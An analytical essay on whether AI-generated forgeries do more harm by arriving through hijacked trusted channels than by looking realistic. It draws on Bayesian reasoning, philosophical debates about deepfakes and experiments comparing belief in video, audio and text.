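# Compromised Trusted Channels and the Danger of AI Forgery

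## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Synthetic media are video, audio, images or text that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or altered. They have become cheap and easy to make. Someone who wants a photograph of an event that never happened can type a description into a commercial service, then ask it to fix the flaws one at a time. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the image generators that work this way and the false pictures already in circulation.

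The claim is that the danger of an AI forgery depends less on how real it looks than on whether it arrives through a channel people already trust, such as a hacked broadcaster, news site, alert app or official account. Public worry has mostly been about realism, but Wu and colleagues come close to the claim. They write that photorealism is only one element of the risk, and that even a flawed picture can cause a serious error if the recipient defers to the sender's apparent authority.

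The claim is about deception, so it doesn't cover a good deal of the harm that AI forgery does. A fabricated sexual image hurts the person it shows whether or not anybody believes it is real, and making one doesn't require capturing a trusted channel. Canada's privacy commissioner, in a finding that Wu and colleagues summarise, cited press estimates that users of the chatbot Grok had generated about 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December 2025.

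### The terms

A deepfake is synthetic video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The word comes from the handle of a Reddit user who posted face-swapped sexual videos in November 2017, and writers have since defined it in several ways. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort 826 papers on the subject. Of the 659 that offered some definition, about 95% treated deepfakes as deceptive, and only 17% allowed for honest uses as well or instead. The philosopher Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, counts any video or photograph that comes from both a camera and a deep learning system, regardless of intent, even if the AI only focused the lens. He accepts that odd result because requiring an intent to deceive has odd results too, such as excluding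 the famous demonstration videos of Barack Obama.

The European Union's AI Act, as AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) quotes it, also applies the word "deepfake" to realistic fakes of "objects, places, entities, or events". A fake photograph of a burning building is therefore a deepfake under the Act, but only synthetic media under the narrower definition given above. Two counts of deepfakes that use different definitions may disagree without either being wrong.

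A cheapfake is a deceptive item made without AI. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, the philosopher Harris credits the term to Britt Paris and Joan Donovan, whose examples include changing a video's speed, hiring lookalikes and misdescribing where footage came from. RAND's 2023 commentary *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* describes an influential cheapfake from the war between Israel and Hamas, in which false captions on a 2020 speech by Kim Jong-un made him seem to blame Joe Biden for the fighting.

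Realism means how hard it is to tell a forgery from a genuine recording by looking or listening. A realistic forgery can still be implausible. RAND describes a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a leading detection program gave a convincing deepfake of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance of being artificial. Human participants put the chance at 70%, partly because they asked themselves whether Putin would really talk like that.

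A channel is the route by which a message reaches its audience, such as a television station, news site, newsletter, app or account. People easily confuse the channel with the speaker a recording shows or the publisher who appears to vouch for it. In March 2022, hackers placed a fake surrender speech by President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of the television station Ukraine 24. The speaker shown was Zelensky, the apparent publisher was the station, and the channel was the station's website. If a stranger reposts the clip on social media, the speaker is the same but the channel is different. If the repost carries the station's logo, it still presents the station as the publisher. Researchers call such a logo or outlet name a source cue, meaning information shown with a message about who published it.

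Routes differ in what an attacker must do to use them. A compromised channel is a genuine one through which an outsider sends messages without the owner's consent. For example, *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported in November that hackers had sent false warnings of radiation and street fighting through Ukraine's Air Alert app, which had 6.6 million active users. An impersonated channel is a lookalike that borrows a trusted name, logo, face or voice without access to the real thing, such as the video in the style of a BBC News report which alleged that Ukraine was arming Hamas. An open channel is one that anyone can use and no one vouches for. An AI image of football fans in Madrid waving a giant Palestinian flag needed only an open channel to reach an audience that RAND puts in the millions.

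These categories describe access to a channel, not how much its audience trusts it. Hackers can take over a station that few people believe, while an anonymous account may have followers who believe everything it posts. Some cases also don't fit neatly into any category. A politician may post a fake on his own account, or a newsroom may broadcast one by mistake, so a trusted channel can carry a forgery without a break-in. In July 2026 Google launched an image-generation tool inside Google Earth and withdrew it within a day, after misleading reconstructions began to spread from a mapping service that people were used to relying on. Anyone testing the claim has to specify which of these situations the test covers.

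### Three versions of the claim

"The channel matters more than realism" can mean at least three things, and the difference has practical consequences.

According to the channel-first version, moving a crude forgery from an open channel to a compromised one increases its harm more than making it more realistic does. This would be true if a crude forgery on a compromised channel does more harm than a realistic one on an open channel.

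In the multiplier version of the claim, channel and realism multiply each other's effects. Realism therefore matters most once a forger has captured a channel, because the channel's audience is disposed to accept a good fake. Chesney and Citron (2018) gave an early form of this idea in *Deepfakes*. They described how someone hacked a Qatari news site and planted false stories with invented quotations from the country's emir, which may have fuelled Qatar's crisis with Saudi Arabia. They then asked readers to imagine the same lie with realistic video and audio.

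The plain-text version rests on the opposite lesson from the same kind of event. The quotations in the Qatari case were only text. If a false sentence on a compromised news site can help start a diplomatic crisis, realism may add little once the forger controls the channel.

Suppose a false story goes out in four ways. To illustrate the differences, the table gives invented numbers for the share of the audience that believes it in each case.

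| Pattern | Open, crude | Open, realistic | Compromised, crude | Compromised, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel first, effects add | 2% | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| Multiplier | 2% | 6% | 10% | 30% |
| Plain text is enough | 2% | 6% | 30% | 31% |

Where the effects add, realism raises belief by four percentage points on either channel, and capture raises it by eighteen. In the multiplier row, realism triples belief on both channels, a gain of four points on the open channel and twenty on the captured one. In the bottom row, where "crude" can be read as bare text, realism raises belief by only one point on the captured channel.

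The channel-first version is true in all three rows, since 20%, 10% and 30% all exceed 6%. Evidence for it therefore cannot distinguish between the multiplier and plain-text versions, which contradict each other. The multiplier version could also be true while the channel-first version is false. If realism multiplied belief by ten and capture multiplied it by only three, the four figures would be 2%, 20%, 6% and 60%. Realism would then raise belief more than capture would, even though capture would still triple realism's effect.

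Which pattern holds affects how to defend a broadcaster. If the multiplier version is right, every advance in video generation makes the next hijacked broadcaster more dangerous, but if the plain-text version is right, such advances add little to the danger, and it makes sense to spend money on the broadcaster's passwords and access controls.

The versions are hard to test outside a laboratory for two reasons. First, a captured channel can make a message more realistic. The false Ukrainian alerts used the app's familiar voice, so even a message that took no skill to forge can look and sound right. Second, a captured channel already has an audience. If a hijacked station deceives many people, the cause may be trust in the station or simply the number of people watching, and only a comparison with an untrusted route of similar reach could separate the two. Experiments can hold the audience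 constant and vary one factor at a time, though researchers may not hijack a real alarm system. Real attacks have real stakes, but the attacker chooses the channel, message, format and timing together.

### Two rival views

On one rival view, realism is the new danger because recordings used to settle disputes. The philosopher Rini (2019) gives the full argument in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*. Most of what we know comes from testimony, meaning what other people tell us. Testimony is worth relying on partly because people who speak falsely or carelessly risk their reputations, and recordings raise that risk. Sometimes recordings correct a false statement directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. More often, Rini thinks,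 recordings work without being played, because people who might be recorded have a reason to be careful. She calls this combination of correction and deterrence an "epistemic backstop". If convincing fakes undermine the authority of recordings, they also damage ordinary testimony, regardless of who controls the channels.

Some direct evidence suggests that a video's appearance affects whether people believe it. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann and Stevnsborg, 2026) reports three studies in which distortions and visible deepfake flaws could lower a video's credibility. A forger who removes those flaws should therefore be believed somewhat more often.

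Critics dispute the special role the argument gives recordings. Habgood-Coote holds that trust in photographs and video has always rested on social norms, not on the difficulty of faking them, and that these norms can survive better software. Newsrooms, for example, treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, denies that recordings are the only backstop and argues that a deepfake does not override all the other evidence people have.

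The realism view and the channel view are less opposed than they appear, because more realistic fakes could make captured channels more dangerous over time, even if the fakes that hackers put on them remain crude. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported Rini's fear that without dependable recordings, people will have only the messenger's reputation to rely on. Harris is calmer about this, since he thinks the force of a video has always depended on its source. But if people come to rely more on trusted messengers, an attacker gains more by taking one over.

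The other rival account holds that what matters is demand for a falsehood, the beliefs its audience already holds, and how many people it reaches, and that both sides focus on the wrong factors. The Madrid stadium picture looked like a video game, but RAND's interpretation is that millions viewed it because they found its meaning heartening. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined the uses of AI that a *Wired* project had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. Half of them were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to reproduce without AI. The analysis therefore recommends studying the demand for misinformation rather than its supply. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also conclude that traditional sources of influence overshadowed generative AI in that year's elections.

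Election material fits this view well, because voters come to it with loyalties. A false missile warning fits less well, because hardly anyone wants it to be true. Prior belief can still play a part, because people in a city that expects an attack have reason to find a warning credible. If demand and prior belief mostly determine whether a forgery is believed, the same forgery should succeed with a receptive audience and fail with a hostile one, and changing the channel should make little difference to either. The channel view predicts that a forgery sent through a captured channel will persuade people who had no wish to believe it.

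### What studies measure

So far, "harm" has meant several different things. Studies of forgery measure the number of people reached, the share who believe the message, the share who act on it, the time until a correction, and the loss of trust afterwards. A forgery can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

The clearest difference is between how many people a fake reaches and what share of them believe it. Hardly anyone sees most misinformation stories, as Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* points out, so a fake that would convince half its viewers may have almost no viewers. A widely seen fake can also deceive more people than a more convincing one with a small audience. A clip that ten million people see and 1% believe deceives 100,000, while a hijacked local station with 20,000 viewers deceives 10,000 if half of them believe it. Laboratory experiments cannot measure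 reach, because the experimenter provides the audience. This helps to explain how the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, could find both that AI content measurably shifts beliefs in experiments and that there is little evidence of it manipulating people at scale.

Action is not proportional to belief. Share prices dipped briefly in May 2023 while a synthetic picture of an explosion near the Pentagon was spreading, and such a dip needs only some quick traders, whatever the wider public thinks. People may also act on an alarm they barely believe. Someone who gives a missile warning a one in ten chance of being true still has good reason to go to the shelter, since the walk takes a few minutes and staying put could be fatal. A survey that counted believers would miss most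 of the disruption caused this way.

A false message may be corrected sooner on a captured channel than on an open one. The captured channel's owner can notice the intrusion and has the standing to deny the message, whereas a fake on an open channel has no owner to retract it. In the Ukrainian case, the Air Force quickly told residents to disregard the alerts. Capture could therefore make people more likely to believe a false message but shorten the time they believe it, and a study that measured only one of these effects would be misleading.

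A forgery can reduce trust even if it persuades nobody. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment in which people who were unsure whether a deepfake was real trusted news on social media less than people who were sure either way, even after the researchers controlled for each person's prior level of trust. For an alert app, the equivalent loss would show up later, in the number of users who ignore a true alarm.

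## Theory: how trust in a source and the look of a recording combine

A message from a trusted channel is evidence that something happened, and so is a lifelike recording of it. Probability theory has a standard rule for combining them. Nobody has good measurements of the numbers that go into the rule, so it can't establish which version of the claim is true, but it does show the assumptions each version requires. It also helps clarify a dispute among philosophers about how much deepfakes damage knowledge.

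### The calculation

The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 9 mean that a claim is nine times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 90%. A viewer starts with prior odds, the odds she would have given the claim before hearing the report. She then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. For a report that comes with a recording, the rule is:

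posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the channel × likelihood ratio of the recording

Here is an invented example. The event is the collapse of a dam, with prior odds of 1 to 10,000.

| Route and recording | Channel's ratio | Recording's ratio | Posterior odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted channel, no recording | 90,000 | none | 9 | 90% |
| Anonymous account, no recording | 90 | none | 0.009 | 0.9% |
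| Anonymous account, video, forging is hard | 90 | 100 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Anonymous account, video, forging is cheap | 90 | 2 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Trusted channel after false reports become 100 times commoner | 900 | none | 0.09 | 8% |

The trusted channel and the anonymous account would each report a real collapse with probability 0.9. The trusted channel would report an imaginary one with probability 0.00001, so the ratio of its two probabilities is 90,000, which is enough to overcome the long odds against a collapse. The anonymous account would report an imaginary collapse with probability 0.01, so its ratio is only 90, and the viewer remains almost sure that the dam is standing.

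A realistic video can make the anonymous post credible if forging is hard, because such footage would then rarely exist without a collapse. If anyone can forge one in a few minutes, an identical video adds very little. As forgery gets easier, recordings become weaker evidence, and the credibility of a claim depends more on the channel it came through.

The bottom row describes a viewer who knows that the trusted channel has become less reliable, as it would after frequent hijacks. She would doubt its true reports too. If the dam really did collapse, she would still give the channel's warning only an 8% chance of being right. A viewer who has not heard about the hijacks would continue to give it a 90% chance, and a hijacker benefits from the delay before viewers find out.

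Prior belief matters as much as either kind of evidence. If heavy rain has already raised the prior odds to 1 to 100, the anonymous post alone raises the viewer's confidence to 47%, the same level the hard-to-forge video produced. Proponents of the demand view emphasise this role of prior belief.

The example also shows why the multiplier and plain-text versions can each look right. Adding the cheap video to the trusted channel's report raises belief from 90% to about 95%, a bigger gain than the same video produces for the anonymous account. But a video with a ratio of 100 adds only ten points for the trusted channel and 46 for the anonymous account. New evidence moves people most when they are in doubt, so a good fake adds little to plain text if a captured channel has already convinced its audience, and much more if the audience is undecided.

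### What a strange message does to trust

An odd message is also evidence about the channel that carried it, so treating the channel's reliability as fixed is incomplete. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave a simple model of this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A reliable source reports an event if and only if it happened. An unreliable source reports it at random, with the same probability whether or not it happened. The viewer doesn't know which kind of source she is listening to, so each report changes her opinion of both the event and the source.

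Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she is 99.9% sure her television station is reliable, and thinks an unreliable station would have a 1% chance of announcing that the dam has collapsed. The chance of a false report is then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, the same as before. After the announcement, she is about 91% sure that the dam has collapsed, and her confidence in the station has also fallen to about 91%.

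Now suppose the station announces a landing by extraterrestrials, to which she gives prior odds of 1 to 10 million. If the other numbers stay the same, she ends up about 1% sure of the landing and about 1% sure that the station is reliable. A hack is now a much better explanation for the broadcast than a real landing. A hijacker therefore has reason to choose a message that is alarming but plausible. An honest station with extraordinary news has the same problem, because its audience may conclude that it has been hacked.

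Real hijackers do not choose messages at random. In *Formal models of source reliability* (2021), Christoph Merdes, Momme von Sydow and Ulrike Hahn compared this model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can be systematically wrong. They concluded that important questions about how people ought to judge sources remain unresolved. If the viewer thinks that any intruder would certainly announce a dam collapse, the chance of a false report rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, and her belief in the collapse falls from 91% to about 9%. A careful viewer therefore has to consider who would want to send this message, as well as how often anyone breaks into the station.

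In *Argument content and argument source*, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2009) used the Bayesian approach to make a more general prediction, that an argument's content and its source's reliability should interact. How far people actually reason this way is an empirical question.

### When the channel and the recording are not separate evidence

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the recording's ratio already takes the channel into account. The channel often matters because viewers assume that a broadcaster has checked its footage, so a video that deserves a ratio of 2 on an anonymous account may reasonably get 100 on the evening news. During a hijack, nobody has checked the footage. An intruder who can send a false report can attach false footage almost as easily, so the footage should add almost nothing to the report's credibility. A viewer who doesn't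 know about the intrusion counts the station's reputation twice, once for the report and again for the video. This gives the multiplier version some theoretical support, though in the dam example the double counting can add no more than ten percentage points to a belief that already stands at 90%.

People can also make the opposite mistake and count one piece of evidence as two. If a newsroom reports a collapse only because an editor saw a clip online, the report and the clip are one piece of evidence. Several clips may be one piece of evidence too. Rini describes how a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm in 2016. The campaign answered that no camera had captured this, but journalists then found two videos of it, shot from different angles. The second video was strong corroboration because nobody could have made a matching fake overnight.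 Harris points out that software could in principle produce a whole set of consistent videos. Once it can, agreement between videos will prove little.

How polished a recording should be also depends on where it supposedly comes from. Sorell gives the example of the actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez's secret recording of the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The sound was poor, as one would expect from a hidden microphone, and this made the recording more convincing. A studio-quality version might have seemed staged. People expect polish from a national broadcaster, so visible flaws there can push the ratio below 1, and a hijacker with only a clumsy fake would do better to send text. If such a fake were ten times as likely to appear when the story was false as when it was true, adding it to the trusted channel's report would cut belief in the dam's collapse from 90% to 47%.

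### How much information cheap forgery removes

The fall in the recording's ratio from 100 to 2 is close to the threat that the philosopher Don Fallis describes in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), which argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris 2022) explains the idea through Fallis's comparison with snakes. Some harmless king snakes have similar colouring to the venomous coral snake. Where only coral snakes live, the pattern is a dependable sign of venom. Where king snakes live too, the pattern carries less information, because it is more likely to appear on a harmless snake. Deepfakes similarly make it more likely that a video will show something that never happened.

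On this account, deepfakes do harm even when nobody falls for one. People who know about them may stop believing genuine videos. Others may correctly believe a genuine video but still not know that the event took place, because believing whatever videos show is no longer a reliable way to learn what happened.

Sorell objects that Fallis treats all deepfakes alike. A documentary might use a deepfaked Franklin Roosevelt to act out things Roosevelt really did, and copies of it would mislead nobody about those events. Deepfakes that circulate only among astronauts on the moon do no harm to a viewer in London, and neither do deepfakes of a minor Moldovan actor she has never heard of. These examples narrow Fallis's claim more than they refute it. The likelihood ratio depends on the chance that this kind of video would reach this viewer by this route if the event had not happened, not on all the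 videos in the world.

Harris reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three accounts of when fakes threaten knowledge. The first, that only existing fakes matter, leaves out fakes that could easily have been made. Suppose a politician's opponents were about to make a deepfake of him using a slur, but dropped the plan when a genuine video of him doing so turned up. People who believed the genuine video could easily have believed the fake, even though it was never made. The second account, that the mere ability to make fakes is enough, seems too sceptical, because people have been able to edit photographs convincingly for years and still learn things from photographs. It also can't explain why a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of him uttering a platitude, when both are equally easy to forge.

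Harris therefore settles on propensity, meaning how likely convincing and relevant fakes are to turn up in a given environment. This depends on how able and motivated some people are to insert fakes and others are to remove them. Propensity fits the calculation well, and it explains why the same realistic video can be strong evidence on a guarded channel but weak evidence on an open one.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply to Fallis with a richer theory of animal signals. They accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives, but argue that the threat might still be negligible. Part of their argument, as Cavedon-Taylor (2025) describes it in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, is that mimicry is self-limiting. If harmless snakes with the coral snake's stripes became too common, predators would stop avoiding the stripes, and the mimics would lose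 their protection. Likewise, if people saw deepfakes everywhere, they would ignore video, and making deepfakes would no longer be worthwhile.

That argument is much more reassuring about open channels than about captured ones. An open channel can fill up with fakes until its users discount everything on it. But if intruders capture a broadcaster once in twenty years, its honest messages still vastly outnumber the false ones, and those are the conditions in which deception works best.

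### Whether recordings can still check what people say

Habgood-Coote notes that the loss Fallis describes is one of degree, whereas Rini fears a change in kind. She draws on philosophers of photography who compare photographs with handmade pictures. Someone who learns about a place from a painting relies on the painter's skill and honesty, much as they would on a witness's. Rini once saw a painting of the Greek temple at Agrigento in Sicily and felt that something was wrong with it. A photograph showed that the painter had arranged the temple and the city in a way that no real viewpoint allows. She could check the painting against the photograph because the photograph's accuracy did not depend on an artist's choices in the same way.

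In her view, recordings can check testimony for the same reason. Once viewers can judge a video only by its maker's reputation, it becomes another piece of testimony and can no longer serve as an independent check on other testimony.

Rini's argument connects two numbers that the formula treats as separate. Recordings give people a reason not to lie, so part of the trusted channel's reliability may come from the risk of exposure. If recordings lose their value as evidence, false reports may become more common on every channel, including those that nobody has hijacked. In the dam example, a hundredfold increase in false reports cut belief in the trusted channel from 90% to 8%. Nobody knows whether the loss of recordings as evidence would cause an increase close to that size.

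Photoshop has made photographs easy to alter for decades, and people still trust one another's word. Rini argues that forged video could be a greater threat because moving recordings are more gripping than photographs, and machine learning lets forgers respond quickly to a challenge and produce fakes in bulk. She also thinks that people have kept trusting photographs partly because they could check them against video. When a still picture in 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden biting his wife's finger at a rally, people looked for the video. If video becomes unreliable too, there may be nothing comparable left to check it against.

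Sorell doubts that recordings support testimony in general. Knowing that he is being recorded would hardly deter a man in a bar from leaving a casual acquaintance a voicemail saying he is working late. If the police stop him on the drive home, he may well tell the truth, but mostly because they have the power to investigate him. Sorell thinks recordings matter mainly where people already dispute what happened, as in trials and journalistic exposures.

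He also doubts that one discredited tape could now cause a general crisis. When the Watergate tape came out in 1974, most Americans followed the same few news sources. Today's audience is spread across many sources, and some people reject even what they watched live. Millions of people saw the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol on television, and many of Trump's supporters have since denied it or explained it away.

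The Capitol example shows that strong loyalties can lead people to dismiss good recordings. Recordings were still useful, though, because prosecutors relied on footage of the same events, as Sorell himself says. A narrower version of Rini's claim still holds and is important. Courts and newsrooms need recordings that can settle disputes, and because forgery is easy, they must work harder to establish where each recording came from.

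### Relying on the source instead

Harris responds to both Fallis and Rini that viewers can rely on sources. *Video on demand* (Harris 2021) argues that an audience may reject the most realistic video from a dubious source and accept weak video from a trusted one. In *Real Fakes* he compares this to trick-or-treating. Even if stories about poisoned sweets were true, children could safely visit houses their parents trusted. The place where a video appears is therefore evidence in itself. Harris admits that people who stick to a few trusted channels miss true things that appear elsewhere.

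The obvious weakness of relying on trusted channels is that someone may hack them. An anonymous referee raised this objection, and Harris discusses it in a note to *Video on demand*. In July 2020, for example, hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users. Harris concedes that perhaps no security can rule out such attacks. But he argues that getting a deepfake onto a trusted channel is much harder than making one, and that better security can make it harder still.

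This defence works only while break-ins are rare. The trusted channel in the example had a ratio of 90,000 because it so rarely produced false reports. A ratio that high justifies relying on the channel, but it also gives attackers a reason to hijack it.

Relying on sources protects people only if they can tell which source they are looking at, and Sorell thinks Harris underestimates how easily people can disguise a source online. A viewer who sees a broadcaster's logo on a reposted clip may give it the broadcaster's ratio of 90,000, when the account that posted it deserves 90. In the dam example, she would then be 90% sure of something when she should be less than 1% sure.

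Habgood-Coote denies that video ever gave people the independent access that Rini describes. Following the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, he compares recordings with instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer doesn't rely on any one person's word, but she does rely on people to design, make and maintain thermometers properly. Likewise, viewers of a news video rely on a practice of filming, editing and publishing, and on the norms that govern it. Sources can also check one another, so the system might still work even if video became just another kind of testimony.

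Rini could reply, as Habgood-Coote acknowledges in a footnote, that anyone who tells viewers to rank videos by their source has already conceded that video has lost its special status. But the two sides can disagree about whether something has changed and still agree that viewers should now find out who vouches for the footage.

Neither side says much about intruders, which leaves a gap in Habgood-Coote's account. A newsroom can punish its own staff for faking footage, but a hijacker exploits the trust that the newsroom's norms have earned without risking that punishment. The norms do nothing to deter the attack, though they can still help afterwards, when real journalists rush to correct the record.

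### Whether more trust makes forgery more dangerous

Cavedon-Taylor describes the relation between trust and forgery as a catch-22. He argues that deepfakes are already good enough to influence elections, yet there is no evidence that they have done so to any significant extent. His explanation is that voters have heard so much spin and lying that they place little trust in anything political, and deepfakes just add to the existing deception.

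Suppose reformers made politics more honest, perhaps through fact-checking and penalties for lying, and voters gradually became more trusting. A deepfake of a candidate would then stand out and be taken seriously, which would give forgers more reason to make one. Cavedon-Taylor concludes that deepfakes provide a reason against making politics more truthful, though other reasons may outweigh it. He offers the scenario as a possibility, not a prediction.

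Cavedon-Taylor's argument is weakest where it moves from trusting politicians to trusting unexplained recordings. These are separate in the calculation. If a senator becomes more honest, her own statements deserve a higher ratio, but an anonymous video of her deserves no higher ratio than before. Voters would also have better grounds for believing her if she called the video a fake. Cavedon-Taylor thinks a politician would need extraordinary credibility for such a denial to work, and that it would still be rational to investigate a plausible recording. That seems right, but his argument depends on voters being credulous, and a voter who waits for an investigation is not.

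The catch-22 requires no such step for a captured channel. The more reliable a broadcaster becomes, the more its audience should believe it, and the more each successful hijack will achieve. But unreliable channels aren't necessarily safer. Suppose the dam is intact. The anonymous account has a 1% chance of announcing a collapse, and the viewer would then think a collapse 0.9% likely. The trusted channel has a 0.001% chance of announcing one, and she would then think it 90% likely. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.00009 for the account and 0.000009 for the channel, so the unreliable source causes ten times as much false belief on average, even though a single false report on the trusted channel does far more damage.

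### From belief to harm

Belief is only one part of the damage. A simple way to put the parts together is as a product:

harm = people reached × share believing × share acting before correction × harm per act

Because the terms multiply, a forgery that scores near zero on any of them does little harm, however well it does on the others.

| Term | What capturing a trusted channel does | What greater realism does |
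|---|---|---|
| People reached | Supplies the channel's existing audience at once | Little directly, though striking footage may spread further |
| Share believing | Raises it, unless the message is wildly improbable | Raises it most among people who are in doubt |
| Share acting before correction | Raises it if people habitually act on the channel's messages; lowers it if the owner corrects them quickly | Raises it if the fake takes longer to disprove |
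| Harm per act | Little directly; the message and the situation mostly determine it | Little directly |

"Believing" here has to mean believing enough to act. Someone living below the dam might leave home if she thought the chance of collapse was at least 5%. She would then leave after a report from the trusted channel, even once its false reports had become more common, because she would still put the chance at 8%. She would ignore a report from the anonymous account, because she would put the chance at only 0.9%. A bank deciding whether to write off every loan in the valley would want to be much more certain.

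A forgery that fewer people believe can still cause more people to act. In the earlier comparison, a widely seen clip had 100,000 believers and a hijacked local station only 10,000. Suppose that 1% of the clip's believers act before a correction reaches them, but 30% of the station's believers do, because they live nearby and the station has told them to leave. The clip then causes 1,000 people to act and the station 3,000. These numbers are invented too, and if the clip spread twice as far and prompted twice the response rate, it would cause 4,000 people to act, more than the station.

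Capturing a channel gives a forger only part of what they need. Sorell lists what it takes to sway an election with false messages, including knowing which voters are undecided and what worries them, judging the right moment, and having access to the media those voters use. A hijacked station provides that access, but the hijacker still has to work out which message would change votes, and the timing may depend on when the break-in succeeds.

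A forgery can also do serious harm without a captured channel or a large audience. Cavedon-Taylor mentions criminals who imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive over the telephone. An employee who knew the executive transferred money to them. The call reached only him, but he acted before anyone corrected him, and the loss was large. The realistic voice made the call seem to come from a trusted source.

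Some harm doesn't depend on belief, so the formula doesn't cover it. Rini quotes a Reddit user who asked in January 2018 for a fake sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov. The user expected that "everyone will know it's fake" and that the video would ruin Kadyrov's reputation anyway. Harris argues that a video can leave viewers with a lasting association between a person and an act even if they distrust the source and believe none of it. A trusted channel would mainly bring such a forgery more viewers.

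## Experiments on how real a forgery looks

In the theory, a lifelike recording contributes a likelihood ratio separate from the channel's. Experimenters can estimate this ratio by changing the medium or quality of a false message while keeping the stated source fixed or leaving it out. Before about 2025, such experiments often found that fake video fooled people no more than text did. But their forgeries were cruder than current ones, and many participants knew they were looking for fakes.

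### The realism heuristic

In 2008, the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar described the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people trust what resembles the world, so they accept a recording of an event more readily than a written account of it. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) explain in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* that this might help a forger because video takes a lot of attention to process, which leaves less for weighing what the speaker says.

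The heuristic predicts that more people will believe a false story as a video than as text. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, add the condition that the video must have no obvious distortions. Hameleers and colleagues add another condition from Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them until something makes them suspicious, such as a claim that conflicts with what they already know.

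Many specialists also expect video to be worse than text. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts gave video deepfakes an average threat rating of 6.19 and fabricated text 5.57, but they ranked text first for health misinformation.

### The same message as video and as text

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured belief that an event took place separately from changes in attitudes and intentions in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. Video was more believable than text, but its advantage in persuasion was much smaller. Wittenberg told MIT News that researchers had to answer such basic questions about video before they could work out how to fight deepfakes. The result supports the heuristic for political video in general, but a forgery may do worse if people notice its flaws.

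For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes of invented political scandals with a professional actor and industry partners, and compared them with the same kind of false story in audio and text. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative American sample. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* puts the share convinced at 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text. The video worsened opinions of its target, Elizabeth Warren, only slightly more than the other versions did, and no more than an ordinary attack advertisement.

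A journal published this work in 2025, but a version was circulating in 2021, so the forgeries date from 2021 or earlier. Groh and colleagues later showed 12 of the project's real and fake videos to new participants, who identified the deepfakes 83% of the time. Two deepfakes of Donald Trump fooled only 3% of viewers. Visible flaws or signs of satire could have cancelled out an advantage that video would otherwise have had.

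*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a similar result from Ireland. An undergraduate made deepfakes that reduced viewers' willingness to vote for the targeted politicians, but the same misinformation in plain text often worked about as well. If a written lie already fools 42% of readers, a forger may gain little by turning it into a video. This fits the plain-text version of the claim, but that version is about captured channels, and neither experiment used one.

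Groh and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of media. In five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, they varied whether people read, heard or watched real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The 501 participants in the first experiment knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. For a later experiment with 1,006 people, the researchers improved the lip-syncing and replaced the actors' voices with cloned ones. They didn't tell these participants how many speeches were fake or give them the right answers. The table shows how often people correctly judged a speech real or fabricated.

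| Medium | Actors' voices, with feedback | Cloned voices, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

Participants recognised fabricated speeches more often on video than in writing, which contradicts the simple prediction. Sound and pictures gave them more chances to notice something wrong, but this advantage shrank as the forgeries improved. Under identical conditions, participants caught 83% of the videos with actors' voices but only 72% of those with cloned voices.

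Another experiment gives an idea of how people respond when the picture has no flaws. Its 206 participants judged whether they were hearing a president or an actor reading the president's words. With sound alone, they attributed 55% of the clips to an actor. When they also saw the genuine footage, this fell to 45%. The true share was half in both cases. The flawless picture made people more willing to accept the voice as the president's, whether it was real or not.

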